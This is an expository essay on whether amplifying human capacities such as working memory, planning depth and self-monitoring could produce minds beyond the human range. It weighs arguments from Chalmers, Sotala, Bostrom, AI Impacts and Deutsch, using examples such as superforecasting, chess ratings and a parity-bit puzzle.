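# Can intelligence be extended beyond the human range by amplifying the capacities in which people differ?

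## The question and the argument behind it

Philosophers and computer scientists have long asked whether intelligence could go well past the best human level. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, when he imagined a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) later set out the reasoning premise by premise in *The Singularity*. One argument that such intelligence is possible starts from the fact that people differ in how much they can keep in mind at once, how far ahead they plan and how many of their own mistakes they catch. Those who do better at these things tend to solve harder problems. If a little more of some capacity lets a person solve harder problems, a great deal more might let a mind solve problems that nobody can solve now.

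A doctor has a puzzling patient whose file holds forty facts that might bear on the diagnosis, including symptoms, blood values, drugs, illnesses in the family and a recent journey. The doctor can think about roughly four of them at a time and goes back to the file for the rest. Suppose a second doctor has the same training, speed and patience, and differs only in being able to hold all forty in mind at once. Four facts form 6 pairs and forty form 780, so the second doctor is much more likely to notice a symptom that matters only in light of the journey. But the first doctor could also find it by working through a written list of all the pairs, which would take a little over two hours at ten seconds each.

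The second doctor is far outside the human range, which is the span of performance on a task from the least to the most able people. Does this doctor have a different kind of mind, or the same kind that reaches answers sooner? Or would facts irrelevant to the illness take up most of the extra capacity?

### Three capacities

Working memory is the small amount of information a mind can hold and manipulate at once. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) gives an everyday test in which people easily repeat a sentence of four to six words a second after hearing it, but begin to struggle when the sentence is long and convoluted. Psychologists measure how much a person holds in chunks. A chunk is whatever memory stores as one familiar unit, so the digits 1066 are four chunks for most people but one for someone who learned at school that 1066 was the year of the Norman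 Conquest. In 1956 George Miller put the limit at about seven chunks. Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* lowered the average to about four by excluding results where the number of separate chunks people held was unclear.

Researchers still dispute what the number four measures, and the answer affects what "forty" would mean. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two schools. On the "slots" theory, each item takes up one of about four places, and people forget whatever does not fit and guess. On the "resource" theory, people can store any number of items, but all the items share one pool, so each extra one makes the others less precise. Depending on the theory, the second doctor either has ten times as many slots or holds forty facts as precisely as other people hold four. Oberauer's own experiments suggest that the limit is on the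 links between items. His participants made more errors as a list of words grew longer, but they mostly gave another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each belonged. If he is right, holding forty facts and the relations among them is much harder than holding the forty facts alone.

Planning means working out the consequences of choices before making them, and planning depth is how many steps ahead an agent does so. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of someone who wants to travel to New York, so they buy a flight, double-check when it leaves and wake up early to pack. Moving a family to New York takes more depth, because the choice of flat determines the school, which determines when somebody has to be home from work.

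The double-check in Carlsmith's example is an act of self-monitoring, or metacognition, which means noticing one's own errors and judging how far to trust one's own conclusions. A diner who adds up a bill, thinks the total looks too low and adds it again is doing the same thing. Someone can plan well but fail to monitor their own thinking, for example by making a detailed and sensible plan around a date they misread.

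### How psychologists measure the differences

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who began this line of research in 1904, used a method called factor analysis to extract what the scores have in common, which is known as the general factor, or g. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test. It describes how scores vary across a population, and psychologists know little about what produces the correlations. Chalmers argues that correlations among humans need not hold in other systems, which matters for any argument about intelligence beyond the human range. A machine might have an enormous working memory and no other abilities, even though people with excellent working memories usually reason well too. Carlsmith takes intelligence to be a loose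 cluster of abilities but thinks it can still be compared, just as a mansion can be preferable to a shack even though houses differ in many ways.

An IQ score is a person's rank in a reference population, converted to a scale with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130. Because the score is based on rank, someone with 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with 70, and a score far above everyone in the reference population has no clear meaning.

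### Three readings of a "qualitatively new regime"

People who expect more capacity to bring a qualitatively new regime in what a mind can do may mean quite different things by it. On the in-principle reading, the amplified mind grasps things no human could grasp, even with unlimited time and any aids. On the in-practice reading, it does things no human or group of humans could do in any feasible time. On the threshold reading, a steady rise in a capacity abruptly widens the range of problems the mind can solve.

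The following example satisfies only the threshold reading. Suppose someone can keep four relations in mind and tries a set of logic puzzles that each require five. She fails nearly all of them, but if she could hold one more relation, she would solve nearly all of them. A small increase in capacity would greatly improve her results. Yet many other people already solve these puzzles, and she would too if she could use a pencil.

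For the in-practice reading, *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a good example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An emulation (a close simulation of a human brain) that ran a million times faster than the original would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. If each step of the work depends on the one before, hiring a thousand people does not help, and no human institution could match the emulation. Still, a human with enough time could follow every step. There is also no threshold, because output grows in proportion to speed.

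The two doctors may be another such case. If the diagnosis depended on some combination of ten of the forty facts, there would be about 848 million combinations to check, and at ten seconds each the doctor with the written list would need nearly 270 years. This figure overstates the second doctor's advantage, because having forty facts in view doesn't mean checking every combination of them, and a good doctor of either kind would rule out most combinations without examining them.

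An example that satisfies only the in-principle reading has to be rather artificial. Mathematicians might be able to check a theorem's proof line by line and use it, yet never see why the theorem is true, however long they studied it. A mind that saw why would grasp something no human could. It would fail the in-practice reading if it proved nothing that the mathematicians could not also prove, and the threshold reading if its insight had grown gradually with its capacity. In less artificial cases, a mind that understood things forever closed to humans would presumably do something with them, so it would normally satisfy the in-practice reading too. The fast emulation shows that a mind can satisfy the in-practice reading without satisfying the in-principle one.

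### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, compares the three forms to ways a baker could improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

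Speed superintelligence fits the in-practice reading but by definition cannot fit the in-principle one. Chalmers goes further and does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence.

Collective superintelligence also fits the in-practice reading, mainly for work that divides into parts, but it is unclear how far the gains go. One commenter in the reading group informally estimated, from four lists of important advances, that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, roughly cancelling the growth in the number of scientists. Other commenters replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A machine collective might escape some of the limits on human groups. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that identical AI systems could pool the raw signal each one learns from, whereas scientists have to read each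 other's papers.

A second doctor with a tenfold working memory seems to belong under quality superintelligence, but the match is loose. The reading group's guide takes Bostrom to mean tasks that humans cannot carry out *in practice*. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) shortens this to a system that "does what humans can't", which could as easily mean tasks that humans cannot carry out in principle. Bostrom's chapter doesn't settle the question, because its two analogies suggest different readings. The analogy between humans and other animals suggests a limit in principle, since a dog will never follow a proof. The analogy between people with and without a particular mental ability suggests a limit in practice, since someone with a poor memory may still follow the proof slowly.

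The threshold reading does not correspond to any of the three forms, because it concerns how a gain arrives, and any of the forms might arrive gradually or all at once. Bostrom also distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do by first building another kind of system. The three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others.

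### The extrapolation in four premises

The argument from human differences to a new kind of mind needs four claims.

1. People differ in these capacities, and the differences affect what they achieve.
2. The capacities cause the achievement and can be raised separately from the rest of the mind.
3. The relation continues above the highest human levels.
4. Its continuation amounts to a change of kind.

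Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability* reports that people with more working memory outperform people with less at reasoning and decision-making, and that working memory capacity and reasoning ability are closely related. In *Superintelligence*, an essay that shares its title with the later book, Bostrom (2009) goes much further than the premise requires, claiming that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

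Results of that kind are correlations, but the second premise requires a causal link. Taller children know more words because they tend to be older, so making a child taller would not increase its vocabulary. Working memory might likewise be correlated with good reasoning because both reflect something else. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a widely shared view that a limited supply of attention keeps chunks active. If that view is right, it may be impossible to enlarge working memory without also changing attention, and any gain in reasoning might come from the change in attention.

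The argument also requires a way to raise the capacity. Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. Biological reproduction has produced every genius so far, but it is not obviously extendible because, as he points out, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Emulating a brain more accurately does not make it smarter either. Engineers can, however, keep improving a learning algorithm.

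Carlsmith supports the third premise by arguing that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, its neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, and it has to fit inside a skull. He takes the variation among humans, and across species, as further evidence that better minds are possible. But that claim is weaker than the premise, because better minds may be possible even if more working memory isn't the way to get them. Chalmers finds little initial plausibility in the idea that humans happen to be at a limit of possible intelligence, but he takes diminishing returns more seriously. In his illustration, a 10 percent gain in one generation of machines leads to 5 percent in the next and 2.5 percent in the one after. Even compounded forever, these gains would total only about 21 percent. The gains from extra working memory could shrink in the same way.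 *From AGI to ASI* also notes that physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence, so the relation cannot continue forever, though the premise only requires it to continue far enough to matter.

The fourth premise must specify how far that is, and the answer depends on which of the three readings is used. Chalmers defines superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He adds that such distances depend on the measure, and that an argument which succeeds on one scale will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. A large number alone cannot establish a change of kind, so someone has to name what the amplified mind could do that people could not.

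There are three main positions, which differ in the premises they accept. People who think more capacity would make a different kind of mind accept all four. Others think humans already have the only kind of general intelligence there is. The physicist David Deutsch takes this view because he holds that a mind able to form any explanation is limited only by speed and memory. People with this view can accept the first three premises and deny the fourth, if it is read as a claim about what is possible in principle. A third group thinks differences among people are poor evidence about intelligence beyond the human range. They accept the first premise and reject the third, some because they already doubt the second.

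## The case that more capacity would make a different kind of mind

Someone who accepts all four premises still has to explain how a mental capacity could be raised past the best human level, and what a mind would gain from that. Chalmers gives a careful argument about how it could happen. Kaj Sotala, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues from research on human experts that the gain would be foresight.

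### Chalmers's extension premise

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His "extension premise" is that AI+ would follow AI within decades, and he argues for it in four steps.

1. If there is AI, people will have made it by an extendible (easily improved) method.
2. If the method is extendible, people will soon be able to extend it.
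3. Extending it will produce AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops it.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition of an extendible method, so the argument depends on step 1. Chalmers defends that step by considering the ways people might build an AI. Programmers have been able to improve almost every program ever written. Engineers who had trained or evolved an AI could improve the algorithm or run it for longer. Even if the first AI came from a method nobody could extend, such as brain emulation, he expects the AI to help researchers find an extendible method.

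People with exceptional working memories come from biological reproduction, and it is not obvious that this process can be extended. They prove that a mind can have a better memory than average, but they do not show how to produce a memory better than the best human one.

Chalmers suggests that people might also enhance brains with genes, drugs, surgery, education or implants, or by giving them better external tools. He expects any enhancement that keeps a biological core to be limited by the speed of brain tissue and perhaps by the brain's architecture, so he sees it as at best an early stage.

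Chalmers also considers the objection that humans might be at a local maximum, meaning that no easy path leads from minds like ours to more intelligent ones. For example, enlarging working memory in a brain that evolved around a small one might make the brain work worse. Chalmers finds this implausible as an objection to AI in general. It has more force against enlarging one part of a human mind, because engineers who build a machine from scratch can start from a different design.

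Chalmers warns that correlations among people may not hold in other systems, but replies that they only have to hold in one type of system that people can build. His argument requires a capacity G that improves a system's ability to create systems with more G, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises along with G. He suggests programming ability for G and some form of reasoning for H. Working memory is a weaker candidate for G, because a mind that can hold forty facts is not obviously good at designing one that can hold eighty.

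An AI+ might be only slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent person, which would not count as a new regime on any of the three readings. To reach greater intelligence, Chalmers supposes that each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. If every generation were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations would multiply intelligence by more than 100, but the size of that increase alone would not establish a change of kind.

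### Sotala's argument from expertise

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala proposes that such a machine would be better at predicting the results of its actions. He takes intelligence to be the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions best further one's goals. Much of his evidence about how people do this comes from the psychologist Gary Klein.

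Klein found that experienced people usually recognise a situation and know what to do without comparing options. In one of his cases, a fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire, but the water had little effect. The room was also much too hot for a kitchen fire, and strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The main fire was in a basement that he did not know existed.

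When experts do not recognise a situation, they may imagine how it arose and what each possible action would cause. Klein found that these mental simulations tend to contain only about three causal factors and six transitions from one state to the next. He suspected that working memory sets the limit.

Klein gives the example of a professor who predicted how the Polish economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. He used three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) and got much of it right. He expected unemployment to rise from under 1 percent to perhaps 10 percent, but it rose more slowly because the government closed unproductive plants more cautiously than it had said it would. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment, ran no simulation, and relied mostly on their political leanings.

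Sotala argues that a machine with a larger working memory could simulate far more factors at once. He points out that computer models already handle thousands or tens of thousands of variables, although flexibly combining many kinds of model in one simulation would take much more memory and computing power.

He uses the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, to estimate what the extra factors would be worth. Participants gave probabilities for events such as Greece remaining in the European Union through 1 June 2012. The best participants, whom the project called superforecasters, had no special expertise on most questions.

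The project scored forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared error in the probability given to "yes" plus the squared error in the probability given to "no". Someone who gives an 80 percent chance to an event that happens scores 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.5, and the worst possible score is 2.

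Sotala takes his figures from a paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues. At the end of the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. People would get these scores if they always gave the actual outcome a probability of about 65 percent and 57 percent, respectively. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which corresponds to about 81 percent. Sotala also reports that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

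The further claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts with access to secret data has weaker support. It comes from a newspaper columnist, who quoted an unnamed project participant as saying that the superforecasters did about 30 percent better. The intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it, though Tetlock believes it.

Some superforecasters divided only a few hours a day among many questions, so Sotala thinks they probably did not consider vastly more factors than other people. He concludes that considering slightly more factors may greatly improve foresight, and that moderately larger simulations could make an AI drastically more capable in the real world.

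### What made the superforecasters better?

Sotala has no count of the factors that either group considered. If the superforecasters did not consider many more than the others, the number of factors may not explain the difference between the two groups.

His own main example suggests that method mattered a great deal. The superforecaster Bill Flack had to estimate the chance that an investigation would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Flack first asked whether polonium could still be detectable after several years, and read about the testing until he was satisfied that it could. He then listed ways it might have got there. Israel or a Palestinian enemy might have poisoned Arafat, or someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. For each possibility, he asked what else would have to be true, such as whether Israel could obtain polonium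 and would take the risk.

Flack never needed to have all of this in mind at once. Like the doctor with the written list, he could deal with one part at a time. Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner describe this kind of analysis as slow and effortful, which suggests that patience was important too.

The results for teams support the same conclusion. Forecasters who shared information in teams had better Brier scores than individuals with similar training, by 0.05 to 0.10 in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. The first-year gain is a large part of the 0.12 gap between superforecasters and everyone else, and it came without any increase in individual working memory. Sotala thinks a machine could gain more than a human team does, because teammates have to read much of the same material and can only share what they learn as fast as they can write and read. This is a good argument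 for collective superintelligence, but its implications for a single mind with a larger memory are less clear.

Superforecasters were given that name because they did well, so some of their first-year lead was probably luck. Luck would not explain their improvement in the second year, but practice or easier questions might. Sotala gives no second-year score for the other participants, so we cannot tell whether they improved too.

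One example does favour Sotala's explanation. A superforecaster who was asked whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production noted that the country had large reserves and could live with low prices, but also that it needed money for social spending and that its rulers might think they could not control the price anyway. He concluded that the answer "felt no-ish, 80%". He could list the considerations but had to combine them by feel, and Sotala takes this as a sign that even very good forecasters cannot simulate how so many factors affect one another. A mind that could do so might well predict better. But people can also model the oil market on a computer, and we cannot tell from this example how much better the larger mind would do than such a model.

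Klein's Polish example has a similar problem. The less sophisticated experts named two factors, below the supposed limit of three, so a larger working memory would not obviously have helped them. They seem to have lacked the professor's knowledge of how the factors were connected. The superforecasters are good evidence that people can become much better at prediction than most, but they do not establish that working memory is the cause, which the second premise requires.

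An earlier draft of the same paper (Sotala 2016) gives separate evidence that the benefits of ability continue to the top of the human range. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people over several decades. Researchers compared the top and bottom quarters of participants in the most able 1 percent of the population. About 32 percent of the top quarter earned doctorates, against 20 percent of the bottom quarter and 1 percent of the general population. Patents were earned by 7.5 percent of the top quarter, 3.8 percent of the bottom quarter and 1 percent of the general population, and by 19 percent of a group selected at one in 10,000.

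If ability stopped mattering above some level, these groups should have done about equally well. Their results make it less likely that the relation flattens just above the best humans. But the results are correlations, and the study selected people for intellectual talent in general, so it cannot separate the effect of working memory from that of the other traits talented people have.

### Could anyone enlarge a working memory?

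Computer memory is cheap, but Sotala concedes that adding more of it would not give more working memory to anything built like a human mind. If someone simulated a brain on a computer, adding RAM (the fast memory that holds the data in use) would not let the simulated person hold more in mind.

The reason may be that human working memory is not mainly storage. Sotala cites a hypothesis by psychologists Nash Unsworth and Randall Engle that people with better working memories are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information. That skill might depend on how the brain's networks are organised, which would make it more like software than hardware. Sotala adds that brain size correlates with g at about 0.4 in brain-imaging studies, so the amount of hardware may matter too.

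On this hypothesis, the doctor who can hold forty facts needs more than the capacity to hold them. If thirty-five of the facts have nothing to do with the illness, an ordinary doctor who ignores those may do just as well as the one who holds all forty. Klein's experts are evidence for this, because they had learned to use only the cues they needed to decide what to do. Sotala accepts that using more data than a decision requires brings no advantage. The larger memory would help most where many facts matter and affect one another.

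An engineer who wanted a machine to consider more at once would therefore have to change how it directs attention. Sotala gives a rough example using LIDA, a computer model of the mind. In LIDA, small pieces of code each look for a particular kind of information and form groups that compete for attention, and the system acts on what the winning group selected. Sotala imagines a version in which several groups can win at once. For the question about Saudi oil, one group might research the country's finances while another looked into what affects the oil price. Each group would have its own workspace and share what it learned, and a supervising process would divide computing power among them.

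Such a machine could research one part of a problem while keeping track of the whole, which a person can easily fail to do. It also looks a lot like a well-run research team with very fast communication. It could satisfy the in-practice reading by doing in a day what would take a team centuries, but nothing in the design suggests that it would understand things the team never could.

Sotala also expects a larger working memory to speed up learning. In the 2016 draft, he cites research on children learning musical instruments. Children who had already learned another instrument progressed faster, and the researchers thought this was partly because they could read music automatically, which left their working memory free for the new instrument. A machine that started with enough working memory might learn to read music and play the instrument at the same time. But the children solved the problem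 through practice, without a larger working memory.

### Limits to prediction

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argues that extra computing power soon stops helping a mind predict further ahead, because uncertainty builds up so quickly. Errors in the starting data grow, a simplified model adds more errors, and a more exact model takes exponentially more computation. Lawrence concludes that there is a limit to how intelligently anything can act.

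Weather forecasts are the standard example. Suppose that errors in a weather model double every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless once they are about a thousand times their original size. That takes ten doublings, or twenty days. Measuring today's weather ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only 3.3 doublings, or just under a week. Each further week would require roughly another tenfold improvement. Where errors grow like this, a mind with a hundred times our capacity might predict only a little further ahead than we do.

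Sotala accepts that the limits are real but replies that nothing suggests people are close to them. The superforecasters' results support this, whatever the reason for their success. With ordinary human brains, they looked three times as far ahead as the other participants. If errors in political forecasts grew as they do in the weather example, that would take an enormous gain in precision, so the other participants were presumably nowhere near the limit.

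He also argues that whether something is predictable depends on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, and an AI might similarly find patterns in areas that now look random. Some events will surprise everyone, but their consequences may be easier to foresee. Tetlock and Gardner found no sign that superforecasters could predict an attack like that of 11 September 2001. They think superforecasters could have predicted its consequences, such as whether the United States would threaten military action if the Taliban did not hand over Osama bin Laden.

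A mind that can react quickly also needs long predictions less. A chess master cannot work out the whole game from the first move but still beats a novice by responding better to each new position. Sotala thinks an AI could outdo people in the same way, without a complete plan.

None of this shows how much better than the superforecasters a forecaster could be. Three hundred days is also a short time in politics. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman concluded from this that the task itself is impossible. They asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Nobody could have predicted the sex of those eggs, even with more working memory.

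Sotala seems to have become more cautious about this. In the 2016 draft, he concludes that the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do in practice. In the revised version, he says that taking more of the world's complexity into account may give an AI an edge in at least some domains. He mentions that a modern airliner is too complex for one person to understand. But teams of people design airliners, so a mind that understood a whole one would have to do something more to satisfy the in-practice reading.

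### How wide is the human range?

People who expect a new kind of mind often argue that the difference between an ordinary person and a genius is tiny on any scale that includes other minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument with two drawings in *My Childhood Role Model*. The first shows the range as it looks in everyday life, with a line running from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The second shows a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line that continues far to the right, with the idiot and Einstein at almost the same point.

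The main support for the second drawing is that human brains are nearly identical to one another when compared with the brains of other animals. If the differences are that small, engineers might need little effort to take a machine from the level of a dull person to that of a brilliant one, and the change would seem to happen almost overnight.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, tested this in *The range of human intelligence* by looking at how long machines took to cross the human range on particular tasks. It reports that chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800 on the Elo scale, which is used to predict results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Beginners are rated around 800 and world champions around 2800.

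AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a forum post that follows a different series of programs, puts the leading program's rating at 1631 in 1984 and above human level by 2005, which is compatible with that estimate. The time varies a great deal for other tasks. A summary by AI Impacts (2020) gives over 30 years for Go, but only 3 years for image classification, where programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

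People also differ widely in what they produce. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Similar bodies also differ in performance, and a mediocre runner may take four times as long as a champion to run a mile. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, though he points out that AI crossed it in less than 7 percent of the field's 75-year history.

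The chess evidence is less damaging to his drawing than it appears. Mice and chimpanzees do not play chess, so the Elo scale begins inside the human range and cannot be used to compare that range with the distance below it. The number of years also depends on how fast computers improved and how hard people worked on the problem. And nearly identical brains could differ greatly at chess, because brains did not evolve to play it and some people may be much better than others at using theirs for it.

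Machines may also spend a long time in the human range because their abilities are uneven. For decades, chess programs could calculate far more positions than any person but were much worse at judging which ones were worth examining. Their overall results were between a beginner's and a champion's, although they were not much like either. Alternatively, geniuses may be far above ordinary people, and ordinary people even further above other animals.

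If the range is narrow after all, a very small difference between brains separates Einstein from an ordinary person, and another difference of the same size might produce a mind as far above Einstein as he was above the rest of us. This makes modest amplification look powerful, and it suggests that a steadily improving machine would quickly surpass human level. But everything we know about the benefits of more capacity would then come from a very short part of the scale, and a trend that holds there might not continue much further. A narrow range therefore makes the third premise more exciting but harder to support.

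If the human range is wide, by contrast, people provide evidence over a long part of the scale, so it is safer to expect that somewhat more capacity than the best human has would bring somewhat better results. But each step also takes more work. If engineers need forty years to get a machine from a poor player's level to a champion's, they may need decades more to get as far again beyond the champion, and the gains will probably look gradual. A wide range is therefore a reasonable basis for expecting minds better than ours, but it gives less reason to expect the abrupt change that the threshold reading describes.

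AI Impacts says its comparison covers only the human range and what lies below it, not how far intelligence could extend above it. It also warns that people might differ widely however hard it is to improve a brain, for example because they carry different harmful mutations. If that is the main reason people differ, neither drawing helps much in working out what a mind with more capacity than any human would be like.

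## The case that humans already have the only kind of general intelligence there is

Some people think that everyone in the human range already has the only kind of general intelligence there is, so it makes little difference to them whether that range is narrow or wide. They expect a mind above the best human to be faster and better informed, but not to understand anything that people could never understand. David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, has argued at length for this view, known as universality. It covers two different abilities, running any program and forming any explanation, and Deutsch argues for each separately.

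### Brains as universal computers

A computer with a few basic operations can carry out any computation that any other computer can, provided it has the right program and enough time and memory. Computer scientists call such a machine universal, or Turing-complete. Even washing machines now contain universal computers. Manufacturers once built circuits that could only run a washing machine, but later found it cheaper to program a general-purpose chip, as Deutsch recalled in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a 2023 conversation hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker.

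Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that all thinking is computation, so human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, except where they lack the speed or memory. Technology can make up the difference, as it has since people invented writing and tallying. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

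The science fiction writer Greg Egan makes a similar argument in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). His 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, he says, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that something similar is true of minds. Aliens from a billion-year-old civilisation would know a great deal that we do not, but "given enough patience, and a very large notebook", we could come to understand it.

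The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the same idea in *The Singularity Is Far* to reject the claim that future AI will be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Universal machines can do things that simpler machines cannot, but no further kind of computer is as far above universal machines, because above a certain level every machine can simulate every other, though perhaps slowly. Aaronson thinks that someone who thought ten thousand times faster than we do would be impressive, but that we could still follow their history by playing it in extreme slow motion.

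A reader of Egan's interview objected that the same reasoning would imply that earthworms could understand us, since they have neurons too. The comparison is unfair because Egan applies his argument only to beings that have mastered abstract reasoning, but it does show that hardware alone does not determine what a being can understand. Deutsch agrees that a universal computer starts with almost no knowledge and has to be given, or has to create, the program for each task. A person whose brain could run the program for understanding some alien theory still could not understand the theory if they could never find that program.

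### The ability to create explanations

Deutsch answers that people can find it, because they can create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He argues that anything that thinks, whether human, alien or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. In his view, a mind either has this ability or lacks it, so nobody could have a superior version.

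Deutsch thinks general intelligence can't come in degrees, because any mind confined to a fixed set of ideas eventually meets problems it can't solve. A mind that can keep solving new problems must therefore be open to every idea. In his conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, he gave the example of someone in 1900 who wanted to know how to produce all the electricity people would want in 2000. Hardly anything was known about the uranium atom, and nobody would have expected it to be part of the answer. A machine built in 1900 that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

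The example is a good reason to think that a mind with forbidden topics is not fully general, but it doesn't show that humans have no such topics. If our brains prevented us from having certain ideas, we might get stuck on some problems without knowing why.

In *David Deutsch* (2022), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether some problems might be insoluble. Deutsch replied that his view is philosophical and no experiment could refute it. But he thinks anyone who claims that something is impossible should explain why. Without an explanation, they might as well claim that a robot reciting prepared lines had replaced Patel a minute earlier. Mathematicians have met this standard by proving that some propositions are undecidable. Deutsch adds that if the laws of physics contained a function nobody could compute, people could still understand its properties.

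This is a reasonable way to decide what to believe, but it is weaker than the argument about hardware. Computer scientists can prove that a machine is universal by showing how it would imitate any other. There is no such proof for explanation, because nobody has a precise account of what an explainer is.

Patel looked for a mind that has the ability to a limited degree. His example was a cat that works out, without having seen another cat do it, that it can open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle. He suggested that the cat was making a guess and testing it, and that if its creativity is limited, ours might be too. Deutsch replied that a cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for moving through unfamiliar surroundings, which also happens to work on door handles. He added that no cat can tell a story, even though storytelling takes much less sophisticated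 programming than catching a rabbit in a forest.

If Deutsch is right about the cat, there is no known case of partial creativity. But his explanation could account for almost any clever animal behavior, so it is hard to see what would count as a partial case.

### What pen and paper can replace

One version of this argument, common in online discussions of AI, concerns working memory. Its supporters accept that there are concepts no human can fully grasp, but they think this is only because the concepts are too large to hold in mind at once. They argue that a motivated person could still master them with pen and paper or a computer.

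A puzzle helps to test this: does a row of ten random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, contain an even number of ones? Knowing nine of the bits doesn't help, because the tenth is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 and determines the answer. Someone who can see only four bits at once is no better off. Of the 1,024 possible rows, 64 have any given pattern in any given four places, and exactly 32 of those 64 have an even number of ones, so none of the 210 ways to choose four places gives any information about the answer.

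Yet someone who knows the method needs almost no memory. She starts with the word "even", reads along the row with a finger, and switches between "even" and "odd" at each 1. For the row 1011001010, she switches five times and ends with "odd". She has to remember only one bit at any moment, and the same method works for a row of a million bits.

Now suppose she doesn't know the rule. She is shown row after row, each with a lamp beside it that lights up when the number of ones is even. She still sees only four bits at a time. The lamp is on half the time, whichever four she watches and whatever their values. If she looks for signs that tend to accompany the light, as a doctor looks for symptoms of an illness, she will find none.

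With a notebook, she could record every row and whether the lamp was on. If she thought of counting the ones, she could check that idea against her records, one bit at a time. But the records would not give her the idea. The number of possible rules for lighting the lamp has 309 digits, so she can't try them all.

She could also experiment by changing one bit at a time, if she is allowed to set them herself. The lamp will switch on or off every time, whichever bit she changes, and the rule is then fairly easy to guess. This takes very little memory, and it supports Deutsch's view that the quality of people's guesses and tests matters more than how much they can see.

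A larger working memory would not guarantee the discovery either. Most people can see 1011001010 as a whole but still have to count the ones. Someone who could memorise all 1,024 rows would always be right about the lamp but might never notice the rule. With forty bits in each row, they would have to memorise about 1.1 trillion rows.

Pen and paper can replace a great deal of memory, which lets people with ordinary memories carry out very long procedures. They help less with discovery, because someone still has to think of comparing the right pages. A computer can do some of this work by trying many rules, but only if someone has first specified what kind of rule to look for or how to search. Similarly, a written list works well for the doctor with forty facts if the doctor knows that the answer depends on a pair of them, but it is much less useful if nobody knows how many facts matter or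 how they are related.

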